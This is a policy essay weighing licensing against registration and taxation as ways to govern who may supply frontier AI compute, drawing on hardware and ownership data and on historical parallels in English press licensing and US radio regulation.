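# Open access versus licensed provision of frontier AI compute, with registration and taxation

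## What frontier AI compute is and how access to it can be governed

Compute, short for computing power, is the capacity of machines to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. Frontier AI compute means the largest clusters of advanced chips, which are big enough to train the most capable models of their time or to serve those models to very large numbers of users. Few firms own such clusters, and some of the best-known AI developers rent nearly all of theirs. Under licensed provision, only firms with permission from an authority may supply frontier compute, and the authority may refuse permission. Under open access, anyone who meets general published conditions, such as registering and paying a tax, may supply or use it.

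Supporters of licensing want an authority to be able to act before a dangerous system exists. Critics reply that licences keep competitors out, centralise power and invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it regulates. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, covers both positions. Both are hard to understand without some idea of what the hardware is and who has it.

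### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large amounts of simple arithmetic that neural networks require. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images and researchers began using for AI around 2010. Analysts usually measure a mixed fleet of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips, made by the American firm Nvidia, that would have the same peak speed.

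A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast networking to work as a single system. Clusters sit in data centres, which supply power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI compute exists and who holds it, counts several buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km). A cloud provider owns chips and rents them to customers, who use them over a network.

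During a training run, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures how many operations hardware performs per second. After the main run, developers refine the model with further training, which usually needs much less compute.

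Running a finished model is called inference. Answering one user uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular models have so many users that Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024. The share appears to be lower at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's 2025 compute split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, and the institute's earlier work suggests that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that applies only to large training runs would therefore cover a fairly small part of what frontier clusters do.

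### Four properties of compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone who has them can easily copy them. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control because an authority can detect, withhold and count them, and because very few firms control their supply. Five of the paper's nineteen authors were then at OpenAI, and the nineteen differed on which policies they would want.

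Large AI clusters are the easiest to detect because each holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Epoch AI tracks them without any legal power to demand documents. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that its researchers work from satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes infer a site's power from the cooling equipment they can see. By September 2026 their database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That left more than half unaccounted for, and photographs of a building cannot show which jobs run inside it, so finding that out requires the owner's records.

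Access to compute can be withheld because a chip is a physical object that somebody possesses. The possessor can cut off a user by disconnecting the machine, and while one customer uses a chip, no one else can use the same capacity. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. But a government that controls the sale of chips may still fail to control their use, because chips can be smuggled or rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally permit.

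Counting compute is the least contentious of the four. Chips have published speeds, memory sizes and connection rates, while there is no good unit for a research team's talent. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI. An authority can therefore measure a cluster precisely and still misjudge how dangerous a model its owner could train on it.

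### The supply chain and the owners

Supply is concentrated well before chips reach the data centre. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, make them. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent, and TSMC's 2020 share of contract manufacturing on advanced processes at about 90 per cent. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest patterns on silicon. A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to join the parts, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats both, along with the chip's own silicon, as possible limits on output.

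The GPU figure slightly overstates Nvidia's position today because it leaves out Google's own processors, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. So buyers have more than one chip designer to choose from, even if the manufacturing bottleneck further up the supply chain remains.

Ownership of the finished hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of the largest machines held by governments and universities had shrunk. Epoch AI also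 estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

The firms that own the chips often don't build the leading models. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five developers used in December 2025, along with the arrangements described in its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Whose chips |
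|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Around 16 million were probably running at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so well over half of the world's AI compute was not doing frontier work. Some of it ranks advertisements and posts at Meta and Google. A rule or tax covering every AI chip would also apply to much of this ordinary business.

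In November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle had more power for computing hardware than any other single site, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### What an authority may do

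Laws and proposals use terms such as "licence", "permit" and "registration" loosely, so the legal power each term refers to matters more than the term itself. Six arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Instrument | Who may supply compute | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|
| Public monopoly | The state, or one body that it appoints | Keep everyone else out |
| Capped licences | Holders of a limited number of licences | Turn away even a qualified applicant once the licences run out |
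| Uncapped licences | Anyone whom the authority approves | Refuse an applicant, attach conditions, withdraw permission |
| Registration | Anyone who files the required information | Demand information and punish false or missing filings, but not refuse an applicant who complies |
| Tax or fee | Anyone who pays | Collect the money and pursue those who owe it |
| No special rule | Anyone | Apply the general law only |

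Rules about who may enter the market are separate from rules about what providers must do or pay once they are in it. A monopoly or a licence determines who may enter, but not how they must operate. A state monopoly might have to serve every customer at a published price or might choose its customers freely, and a licensed firm might pay heavy taxes or none. Registration with a tax leaves entry open but can still carry demanding duties. A law could require every registered provider to verify its customers' identities (a know-your-customer check), report large jobs and admit inspectors, without letting any official choose who participates. People can therefore favour strict safety duties without favouring licensing, and a licensing regime may impose hardly any duties.

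Licensing, registration and taxation can have similar effects in practice. A licensing authority that approves every applicant within a week is running something close to a register. Registration duties that cost millions to meet, or a high enough tax, will keep small firms out as surely as refusing them a licence.

A licence adds the power to refuse permission in advance, and to withdraw it later without waiting for a court conviction. How useful this is depends on whether officials can tell dangerous applicants from safe ones when they apply. If the danger appears only later, in how a provider behaves or what a customer does with the chips, inspections and reporting would catch more of it, and a registration scheme can require both.

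### Whom the rule binds

The same policy instrument has different effects depending on where in the supply chain it applies. The United States has already intervened at several points. Export controls introduced in October 2022 barred chip sellers from supplying Chinese organisations with the chips most relevant to AI. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since repealed, applied further down the chain. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required owners of large clusters to report their location and computing power, extended reporting to cloud providers with large foreign customers, and required developers to notify the government of frontier training runs and share their safety tests.

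A chip seller knows who bought the chips but little about what happens to them afterward. A compute provider knows its customers and how much compute they use, but not necessarily what they are making, while the developer knows the model itself. Rules aimed at the people who use a finished model are the hardest to enforce, because a single copy can run on relatively few chips, and once someone has released or stolen the weights, copies may be anywhere.

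The firms bound by a licence requirement depend on whether it applies to compute providers or to large training runs. For example, SpaceX owns Colossus 2, and Epoch AI (2026) lists Anthropic as a user from June 2026. A licence requirement for compute providers would bind SpaceX, but Anthropic could still rent from any licensed provider. A requirement for large training runs would bind Anthropic wherever it rented, and would cover SpaceX only because SpaceX also trains models. Google designs chips, owns clusters, develops models, and rents capacity to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory. A cap on provider licences would strengthen a firm in Google's position against rivals that depend on it for compute.

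### From a legal limit to a number of chips

Rules on compute come in three units: FLOP for a job, FLOP/s for a cluster, and total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation, meaning the number of binary digits used to store each number. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is just under 1,000 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. Hence:

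- number of H100s = limit in FLOP/s ÷ 10^15
- number of H100s = limit in total TPP ÷ 15,800
- time for a run, in seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The figures below assume 40 per cent.

Executive Order 14110 set its cluster limit at 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each, or about 1.58 billion TPP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's limit for reporting a model, would take such a cluster 10^6 seconds (11.6 days) at peak speed, or about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

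| H100s | Peak FLOP/s | Total TPP | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 15.8 million | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 158 million | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 1.58 billion | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10^21 | 15.8 billion | 2.9 days |

Training time is proportional to the size of the run, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as long. The table also shows a gap between the two kinds of limit. A developer with 50,000 H100s is at half the cluster limit and can still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. A hardware limit slows such a run but doesn't prevent it, and an authority that wants to know about the run has to ask the developer or the provider.

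Power use gives a rough cross-check. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which makes about 128 megawatts for 100,000 H100s before networking, storage and cooling. A load that large is hard to hide. Clusters of this size were rare when the order came out, but Epoch AI's data on the largest sites shows Colossus 1 reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents ten months later, in September 2024. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since, so a fixed limit meant for a few future machines soon covers many existing ones.

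An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so a limit of 10^20 operations per second could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000 if it doesn't specify the precision. TPP avoids this ambiguity because it multiplies speed by bit length, and halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds where possible, so its figures match the 16-bit method used here only for chips with the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed as the H100.

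None of these units measures inference capacity well, because inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A provider that bought chips with better memory could stay under a limit in FLOP/s and still serve far more users than the people who set the limit intended.

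## Printing in England: a licensed monopoly, then taxes and registration

In 1557 the English government gave a London guild a near-monopoly on printing, and later licensing rules capped the number of printers and of the craftsmen who made their type. After those rules lapsed in 1695, anyone could print, though the government taxed newspapers from 1712 and required owners to register their presses from 1799.

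### The Stationers' Company

The Stationers' Company began in 1403 as a guild of scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers, before England had any printers. In 1557 Queen Mary granted 97 of its members a royal charter. The *Charter of Incorporation* barred everyone else from printing books for sale unless they held a royal licence.

The Company's officers could enforce this themselves. The charter, which appears in English in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*, allowed them to search any printer's, binder's or bookseller's premises as often as they pleased, and to seize or burn books printed against the law. They could also jail offenders for up to three months without trial and fine them £5, which the Company shared with the Crown.

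A member who wanted to print a book got the wardens' permission and entered the title in the Company's register. The entry gave him the sole right to print that title, with no time limit. Authors couldn't hold the right because they weren't members.

Historians often describe the charter as a bargain in which the Company policed the press for the Crown in return for a monopoly. Mary's preamble supports this view, since it complains of seditious and heretical books and offers the charter as a remedy. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that the Crown got much. The guild had already asked for a charter in 1542, so the idea may well have been its own. A year after granting the charter, Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books printed secretly in England. When the Protestant Elizabeth came to the throne, she confirmed the charter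 almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be strange if she had seen it mainly as a tool of religious censorship.

Earlier scholars' counts, which Deazley cites, support his account for the first decades. Approval by a bishop or another official was separate from the wardens' permission, and only about fifty of the roughly 1,600 titles entered between 1557 and 1571 had official approval. The share of titles with this approval was 3 per cent in the 1560s and reached 42 per cent in the 1580s. The members therefore had their monopoly a generation before the Crown had anything like systematic censorship.

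### Twenty printers and four founders

The Court of Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, tightened the rules by decree in 1586 and again in 1637. The 1586 decree limited how many apprentices each Company member could take, which limited how fast the trade could grow. Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, quotes the historian Blagden's view that the Company promoted both decrees for its members' benefit and won the government over by promising better safeguards against schismatic books.

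The Star Chamber's 1637 decree, which appears in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named twenty master printers and barred all others from working in England, except the King's printers and those of the two universities. Each of the twenty had to give a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books, and find sureties to guarantee payment. Anyone who set up a press without permission faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London. The decree also named four founders and forbade anyone else to cast metal type.

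The decree lasted only four years, according to the Grolier Club's *A decree of Starre-Chamber concerning printing*, because Parliament abolished the court. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II wanted the controls back and blamed the liberty of the press for the recent rebellion. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) describes a group of printers who resented the booksellers' hold on the Stationers' Company and asked the King for a company of their own. They told him this was the only way to stop seditious printing. He turned them down, but evidently anyone who wanted a monopoly could argue that public safety required it.

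The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* covered the whole printing trade, from equipment makers to booksellers.

| Whom the Act bound | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Type founders | Four at most, chosen by the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London; had to tell the Company who had ordered type |
| Joiners, carpenters and smiths | Had to tell the Company who had ordered a press or its ironwork |
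| Landlords | Had to tell the Company before letting a room for printing |
| Master printers | Twenty at most, chosen by the same bishops; two presses each, or three for past heads of the Company; £300 bond |
| Anyone publishing a book | Entry in the Company's register, and a licence from an official who depended on the subject: a judge for law, a secretary of state for politics, a bishop for most other things |
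| Importers | Port of London only; packages stayed shut until a scholar and a Stationer came to inspect them |

The limit on type founders could catch printers who would never have asked for a licence. A joiner and a smith could build a press together, and England had plenty of both. Making type took a rarer skill, and type wore out, so an illegal printer eventually needed a founder. Officials who watched four workshops could in principle find out where most new type went, and anyone importing type also had to notify the Company. Section X of the 1662 Act keeps the limit of four, although Deazley lists the regulation of founders among the rules that Parliament dropped that year.

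The cap on printers was slower to take effect. Masters already in business could carry on, and the bishops could appoint no new ones until deaths had brought the number down to twenty. Twenty masters with two or three presses each would have had 40 to 60 presses, but in 1686 London had 55 printers with 145 presses. Many of the extra printers probably set up while the Act was out of force, from 1679 to 1685, although there may have been more than twenty all along.

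Enforcement was also doubtful because it relied partly on the Company's wardens, who were policing their own trade. They could search for illegal printing, as could the King's messengers. The Act gave the wardens a good reason to look for pirated books, because the owner of a title could claim half of a fine of six shillings and eightpence on every copy. Roger L'Estrange, the Crown's Surveyor of the Press from 1663, had little faith in their zeal against sedition. He thought the printers and booksellers who were supposed to help control the press were undermining it.

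### Why the Act lapsed

The Commons declined to renew the Act in February 1695, without a formal vote count. The Lords put it back into the bill, and on 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen objections. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* includes them. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

The Commons' first complaint was that the Act had failed in its purpose. It set no penalty for seditious books as such, leaving their printers to the common law, which could already punish them, yet it imposed heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither church nor state. Many of the other objections were about trade. The Company could block harmless books by refusing to register them, and its members could enter other people's work as their own. Limits on numbers kept trained printers and type founders out of their own trade. Licensers had no fixed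 fee. The bishops had no deadline for sending someone to inspect imported books, so a merchant could go bankrupt waiting, or wet books could rot.

Some rules were unworkable. A smith had to report ironwork meant for a press, but he might not know what his customer wanted the iron for. A customs officer wasn't allowed to open a packet of books without the inspectors, but he couldn't know it held books until he opened it.

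The philosopher John Locke had supplied much of this. He wrote in 1693 to his friend Edward Clarke, the member of Parliament who later presented the eighteen objections, and set out his case at length in 1694. He objected above all to the Company's monopoly of the Latin classics, which it printed badly and sold at what he called "excessive rates". The Company could also keep out the better foreign editions that scholars might have bought instead. Locke thought it absurd that anyone should own the works of authors who had lived before printing. For the works of living authors, he suggested that ownership end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first printing.

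Deazley concludes that freedom of speech had little to do with the lapse, and most of the list supports him. A few items fit less well because they are complaints about arbitrary power as well as prices. The Commons objected to searches of private houses by day or night, and to a ban on "offensive" books, because the Act never defined the word. They pointed out that if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, his officials would have had their own idea of what was offensive. They also saw no reason for the Act to exempt one stationer, John Streater, by name from all of its rules.

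### Printing without licences

Four newspapers started in London within two weeks of the lapse. Bristol invited a London printer, William Bonney, to set up there in 1695, and another moved to Shrewsbury the same year. According to *Popular Print in a Regional Capital*, printing returned to Norwich in 1701, and the city's first newspapers appeared that year. Norwich had three well-established booksellers by then, so the city already had readers when printing returned.

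Printers later spread to smaller towns. *Quaker Printers, 1750-1850* counts nearly twenty places outside London where Quakers had books printed and sold by 1750, and 150 in England by 1850. According to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*, the number of newspapers printed in England each year grew far faster than the population, from under a million in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780.

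The end of licensing can't explain all of that, since more people were also learning to read. But a provincial press probably could not have developed under the Act, which allowed printing only in London, York and the two universities. The historian Barker finds no provincial newspapers before 1695. Her later figures are useful because other controls came in as the numbers rose.

| Date | Provincial newspapers in England, from Barker | Controls in force |
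|---|---|---|
| Before 1695 | None | Capped printers, licences for books |
| Early 1720s | Over 20 | Stamp duty |
| About 1750 | Over 40 | Stamp duty |
| 1800 | Over 70 | Stamp duty, registration of presses |
| 1832 | 130 | Higher stamp duty, registration, sureties from publishers |
| About 1842 | Over 200 | Lower stamp duty, registration, sureties |

The Stationers lost their control over who could print but kept pressing for the protection of titles, and Parliament granted some of it in the first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne of 1710. The Act of 1662 had tied ownership of a text to control of the presses, but the new statute protected ownership without restoring that control.

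### Stamp duty and the registration of presses

From 1712, newspapers paid a stamp duty on each copy, but new papers kept appearing, as the table shows. Gale, a reference publisher, says the duties cut newspapers' size and circulation. After a second Act in 1725, some papers had to charge more, but none closed.

Publishers also found ways around the newspaper taxes. *A chronological hand-list of eighteenth century newspapers* records a Bristol paper that kept changing its title between 1743 and 1749 to avoid a separate duty on advertisements. The paper's owner is thought to have published his first issue while in jail for debt, which suggests that starting a newspaper didn't take much money.

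A fixed duty raises the price of the cheapest products by the largest proportion. A penny a copy doubles the price of a penny paper but adds only a sixth to the price of a sixpenny one. In the eighteenth century, the tax therefore probably shut out poorer readers more than it shut out publishers.

That changed at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, when Parliament raised the duty and soon afterwards made newspaper publishers provide sureties against future fines. A publisher now needed money, and friends with money, before the first issue, much as a master printer had under the Act of 1662. The requirement excluded people without such friends, whatever they meant to print. Radicals who wanted working-class readers responded by leaving off the tax stamp and selling their papers illegally at a fraction of the legal price, and many of the sellers went to prison.

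Parliament then cut the duty, and over the next few decades it abolished the newspaper taxes, the sureties and the register of presses. Barker's figures fit the idea that the heavier duty had held newspapers back. Provincial titles increased by about 2 per cent a year between 1800 and 1832, and by more than 4 per cent a year over the following decade, when the duty was cut. Politics was also changing as more men gained the vote, so the tax cut was probably not the only reason for the faster growth. The figures also count titles rather than copies sold, and a tax on each copy should affect sales most.

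Neither the duty nor the register let officials read a paper before it came out, which is why Gale calls the stamp duties "no substitute for licensing". To control what newspapers printed, governments prosecuted them for seditious libel, an offence that came to cover almost any criticism of the monarch or government. The penalties included heavy fines, indefinite imprisonment and expensive bonds for good behaviour, any of which could ruin a small publisher. People could therefore enter the trade freely but had good reason to be careful about what they printed.

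Registration made such prosecutions easier. Under an Act of 1799 against seditious societies, anyone who owned a press had to notify the local clerk of the peace, who filed the notice and issued a certificate. Unlike the bishops, the clerk had no power to choose among printers. Some of the certificates survive in Berkshire, and BBTI, an index of people in the British book trade, uses them as one of its sources for identifying printers.

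The register doesn't seem to have kept many people out, since provincial newspapers nearly doubled in number in its first three decades. The authorities could use it to find each lawful press and the person responsible for it. It is harder to judge whether this made printers more timid. A count of newspapers wouldn't show how often printers turned down risky pamphlets because the magistrates had their addresses, and an unregistered printer could still print such pamphlets in secret.

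A joiner and a smith could build a printing press small enough to fit in a cellar, whereas a frontier data centre is hard to hide and depends on chips from a few manufacturers.

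## Radio and telephone in the United States: when registration failed and when it worked

Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same city drown each other out, and registering their owners does not prevent this. The United States began regulating radio in 1912 with something close to a register, then replaced it in 1927 with licences that a commission could refuse. The rules for telephone equipment moved in the opposite direction. Until 1968, subscribers could attach only what the telephone company supplied, but by the late 1970s they could plug in any device whose design the manufacturer had registered with the government.

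### Licences that the government could not refuse

The Navy had at first claimed all radio frequencies. Private telegraph operators wanted access too, and Congress granted it in the Radio Act of 1912. Anyone sending radio signals across state lines now needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and operating without one could mean a $500 fine and the loss of the equipment. The licence was free, but it didn't give the holder exclusive use of a frequency.

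The Act's "licence" was really a form of registration. The House committee behind the bill said the Secretary would have no discretion over whom to license. It described the scheme as "an enumeration of the wireless stations of the United States", much like the papers the government already issued to some 25,000 merchant ships.

This was good enough for telegraphy, in which a modest number of stations sent point-to-point messages. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh read out election results. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reproduces a count of 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. The Commerce Department caused some of the early interference by putting them all on a single frequency, 833 kilohertz (kHz), so that stations within range of each other had to take turns. As the channel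 filled up, Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, began refusing licences.

One of the companies Hoover refused was Intercity Radio, which had sent telegrams by wireless between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its licence ran out in November 1921, and he said he could find no wavelength for it that wouldn't interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington held that he had to issue the licence anyway. He could choose only the wavelength, and he should pick the one that would cause the least interference. The judges accepted that some interference would remain, because they thought Congress meant to reduce it and had never expected to eliminate it.

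Hoover then opened about 70 channels to broadcasters and gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA. When those channels filled up, he made stations share hours and dealt with new applications as slowly as he could. In 1925 the established broadcasters asked him to stop issuing licences, and he agreed, although the court had ruled that he couldn't refuse them.

A newcomer could still buy an existing station, because the department let the licence pass to whoever bought the equipment. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one for $50,000 in 1924. In 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. Radio was still formally open to every applicant, and the Chicago Federation of Labor, a trade union body, applied for a free licence instead of buying a station. In January 1926 the department told it that every frequency was taken,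 and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the going price was $250,000.

### Zenith and the breakdown of 1926

The informal system lasted until Zenith, a radio manufacturer, challenged it. Zenith's licence allowed it to broadcast from near Chicago only on Thursdays from ten to midnight, and then only if General Electric didn't want the time for its Denver station. Zenith broadcast at other times and on a wavelength its licence didn't cover, and the government prosecuted it.

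In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal judge in Illinois ruled for the company. He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations into the Act and had given the Secretary neither the power to add his own nor a standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric. Because the Secretary had no authority to impose the restriction, he concluded, the company had committed no crime by breaking it.

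Hoover asked the acting attorney general for an opinion instead of appealing. On 8 July 1926 the acting attorney general replied that the government could not control stations' wavelengths, power or hours, but still had to license everyone who applied.

By December, according to a press report that Hazlett quotes, about 75 new stations had gone on the air and about as many existing ones had moved to frequencies they preferred. Listeners heard squeals, whistles and jumbled words. If the total had still been near its 1924 level of a little over 530, the new stations increased it by only about a seventh. Stations that Hoover had already admitted caused much of the trouble, so the government needed a way to keep existing stations on their assigned frequencies as well as a way to keep new ones out.

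### The Radio Act of 1927

The Radio Act, which became law on 23 February 1927, created the Federal Radio Commission and let it grant or refuse licences according to the "public interest, convenience or necessity". Licences were temporary and still free. The commission's powers went beyond preventing interference. According to the text of the Act on the website Early Radio History, it could decide what area each station served, require stations to keep records of their programmes, and make special rules for networks.

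The commission sent stations back to the frequencies that Hoover had assigned them. Many non-profit stations had done badly in his 1923 allocation. In April 1927 the commission declined to widen the broadcasting band beyond 550 to 1,500 kHz, on the grounds that listeners would have to buy new sets. It preferred applicants with good equipment, money, trained staff and a full schedule, which nearly always meant the established commercial stations. It created 24 clear channels, on which a station could broadcast at high power with little interference, and gave 21 of them to stations affiliated with networks.

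The commission also used its licensing power to control what people broadcast. Hazlett (1987), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a Los Angeles preacher who lost his station in 1930 because the commission thought his attacks on officials and rival clergymen were "sensational rather than instructive". Nobody could have refused him a licence for that under the 1912 Act.

| Period | What the government could do | How a newcomer got on the air |
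|---|---|---|
| 1912 to 1923 | Had to license qualified applicants, though Hoover refused some | Applied for a free licence |
| 1923 to early 1926 | Could choose a wavelength but not refuse a licence; in practice stopped issuing them | Applied early, or later bought a station |
| July 1926 to February 1927 | Had to license, and could not enforce frequencies or hours | Applied, then picked a frequency |
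| From 1927 | Could refuse in the public interest | Persuaded the commission, or bought a station with its approval |
| From 1994, for many new licences | Defined the licences and sold them | Outbid the others |

### Had open entry failed?

In a 1943 case about radio networks, Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that the spectrum was too small for everyone who wanted to use it, and that radio needed regulation as much as cars needed traffic control. On this reading, Congress tried open entry, saw it produce chaos, and had to regulate.

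The economist Ronald Coase attacked this argument in a 1959 article, which *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes at length. He pointed out that nearly everything in an economy is scarce, and governments don't usually decide who gets it. If one person tried to grow wheat on a field while another parked cars there, the result would be as chaotic as radio in 1926. Property law prevents that by giving someone the exclusive right to the field, which he can then sell. Coase wanted the government to create similar rights in frequencies and auction them. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he thought the aim should be to get the most value out of the spectrum, even if some interference remained.

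Coase believed Congress had never considered this. Hazlett agrees with him about property rights but argues that the lawmakers knew what they were doing. Before 1927, stations were being sold at prices that included the value of the frequency, and government officials explained this market to senators. In the autumn of 1926 an Illinois court also began to recognise property rights in frequencies. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station WGN had sued a local rival that had moved to within 40 kHz of its frequency. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the judge held that WGN had earned a right to its frequency by using it and investing in it, and ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kHz away. The Federal Radio Commission later adopted the same distance between local stations.

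Congress passed the Radio Act three months after the judge confirmed his order. Hazlett thinks the timing was not a coincidence. Established broadcasters wanted protection from newcomers, politicians wanted a say in who used a powerful medium, and licensing under a vague public-interest standard gave both some of what they wanted. The industry had called for an end to new licences and voted against widening the band at Hoover's 1925 radio conference.

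The refusal to widen the band is Hazlett's best evidence, because more channels would have meant less interference. The commission's worry about listeners' old sets is hard to take seriously, because those sets would still have received the old band while new ones picked up more stations. The alternative was to close stations, and one trade magazine wanted to eliminate about 400.

Hazlett's case for resolving the problem through the courts is weaker. *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order by one trial judge and, as he acknowledges, couldn't settle the question for the whole country. Courts might have taken years to work out who owned which frequency where, particularly when signals crossed state lines.

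Moss and Fein offer a third explanation. Some lawmakers did understand that property rights could end the interference, but they feared that a few rich companies would buy up the airwaves and control political debate. Newspapers raised no such problem because there was no obvious limit to their number. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that the American people would never let broadcasting fall into the hands of one group. Moss and Fein think such statements were sincere, though they accept that self-interest may have played a part. If Congress wanted many independent voices, the commission worked against that aim by giving most of the clear channels to the networks.

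Property rights would also have kept out latecomers who couldn't pay a frequency's owner. The Chicago Federation of Labor couldn't have afforded $250,000 under *Oak Leaves* any more than it could under Hoover. The breakdown of 1926 is therefore good evidence that broadcasters needed exclusive frequencies and that registration alone couldn't provide them. But it doesn't do much to show that officials had to choose among applicants on merit, since stations had divided up frequencies fairly peacefully for three years before the *Zenith* ruling without any public-interest test.

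### Auctions and unlicensed bands

For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, chose between rival applicants at hearings. The winners paid nothing for their licences and could later sell them with their stations if the FCC approved. Hazlett uses another economist's estimates to put the annual value of the licences held by 492 television stations in 1975 at about $847 million in 1985 dollars, or about $1.7 million per station. Even the president of CBS, who was known as the intellectual of the industry, said in 1958 that he had never considered auctions. Congress later let the FCC award some mobile-phone licences by lottery, which saved the cost of hearings.

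The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. It defines each licence by its frequencies and area, bidders compete for it, and the winner has considerable freedom over how to use it. Auctions still cap the number of licences and favour companies with money, but officials no longer have to judge which applicant is most deserving. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that auctions had saved Americans about $17 billion in losses from bad allocation. They call the figure a rule of thumb, and they are admirers of Coase.

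Auctions changed how the FCC chose licence holders. In 1985 it had also opened some bands to users without licences. The maker of a device must show that it meets technical rules, including power limits, and anyone may then buy and use it. Users get no protection from interference by other lawful devices. Wi-Fi developed in these bands, and a household can run a router without notifying the government.

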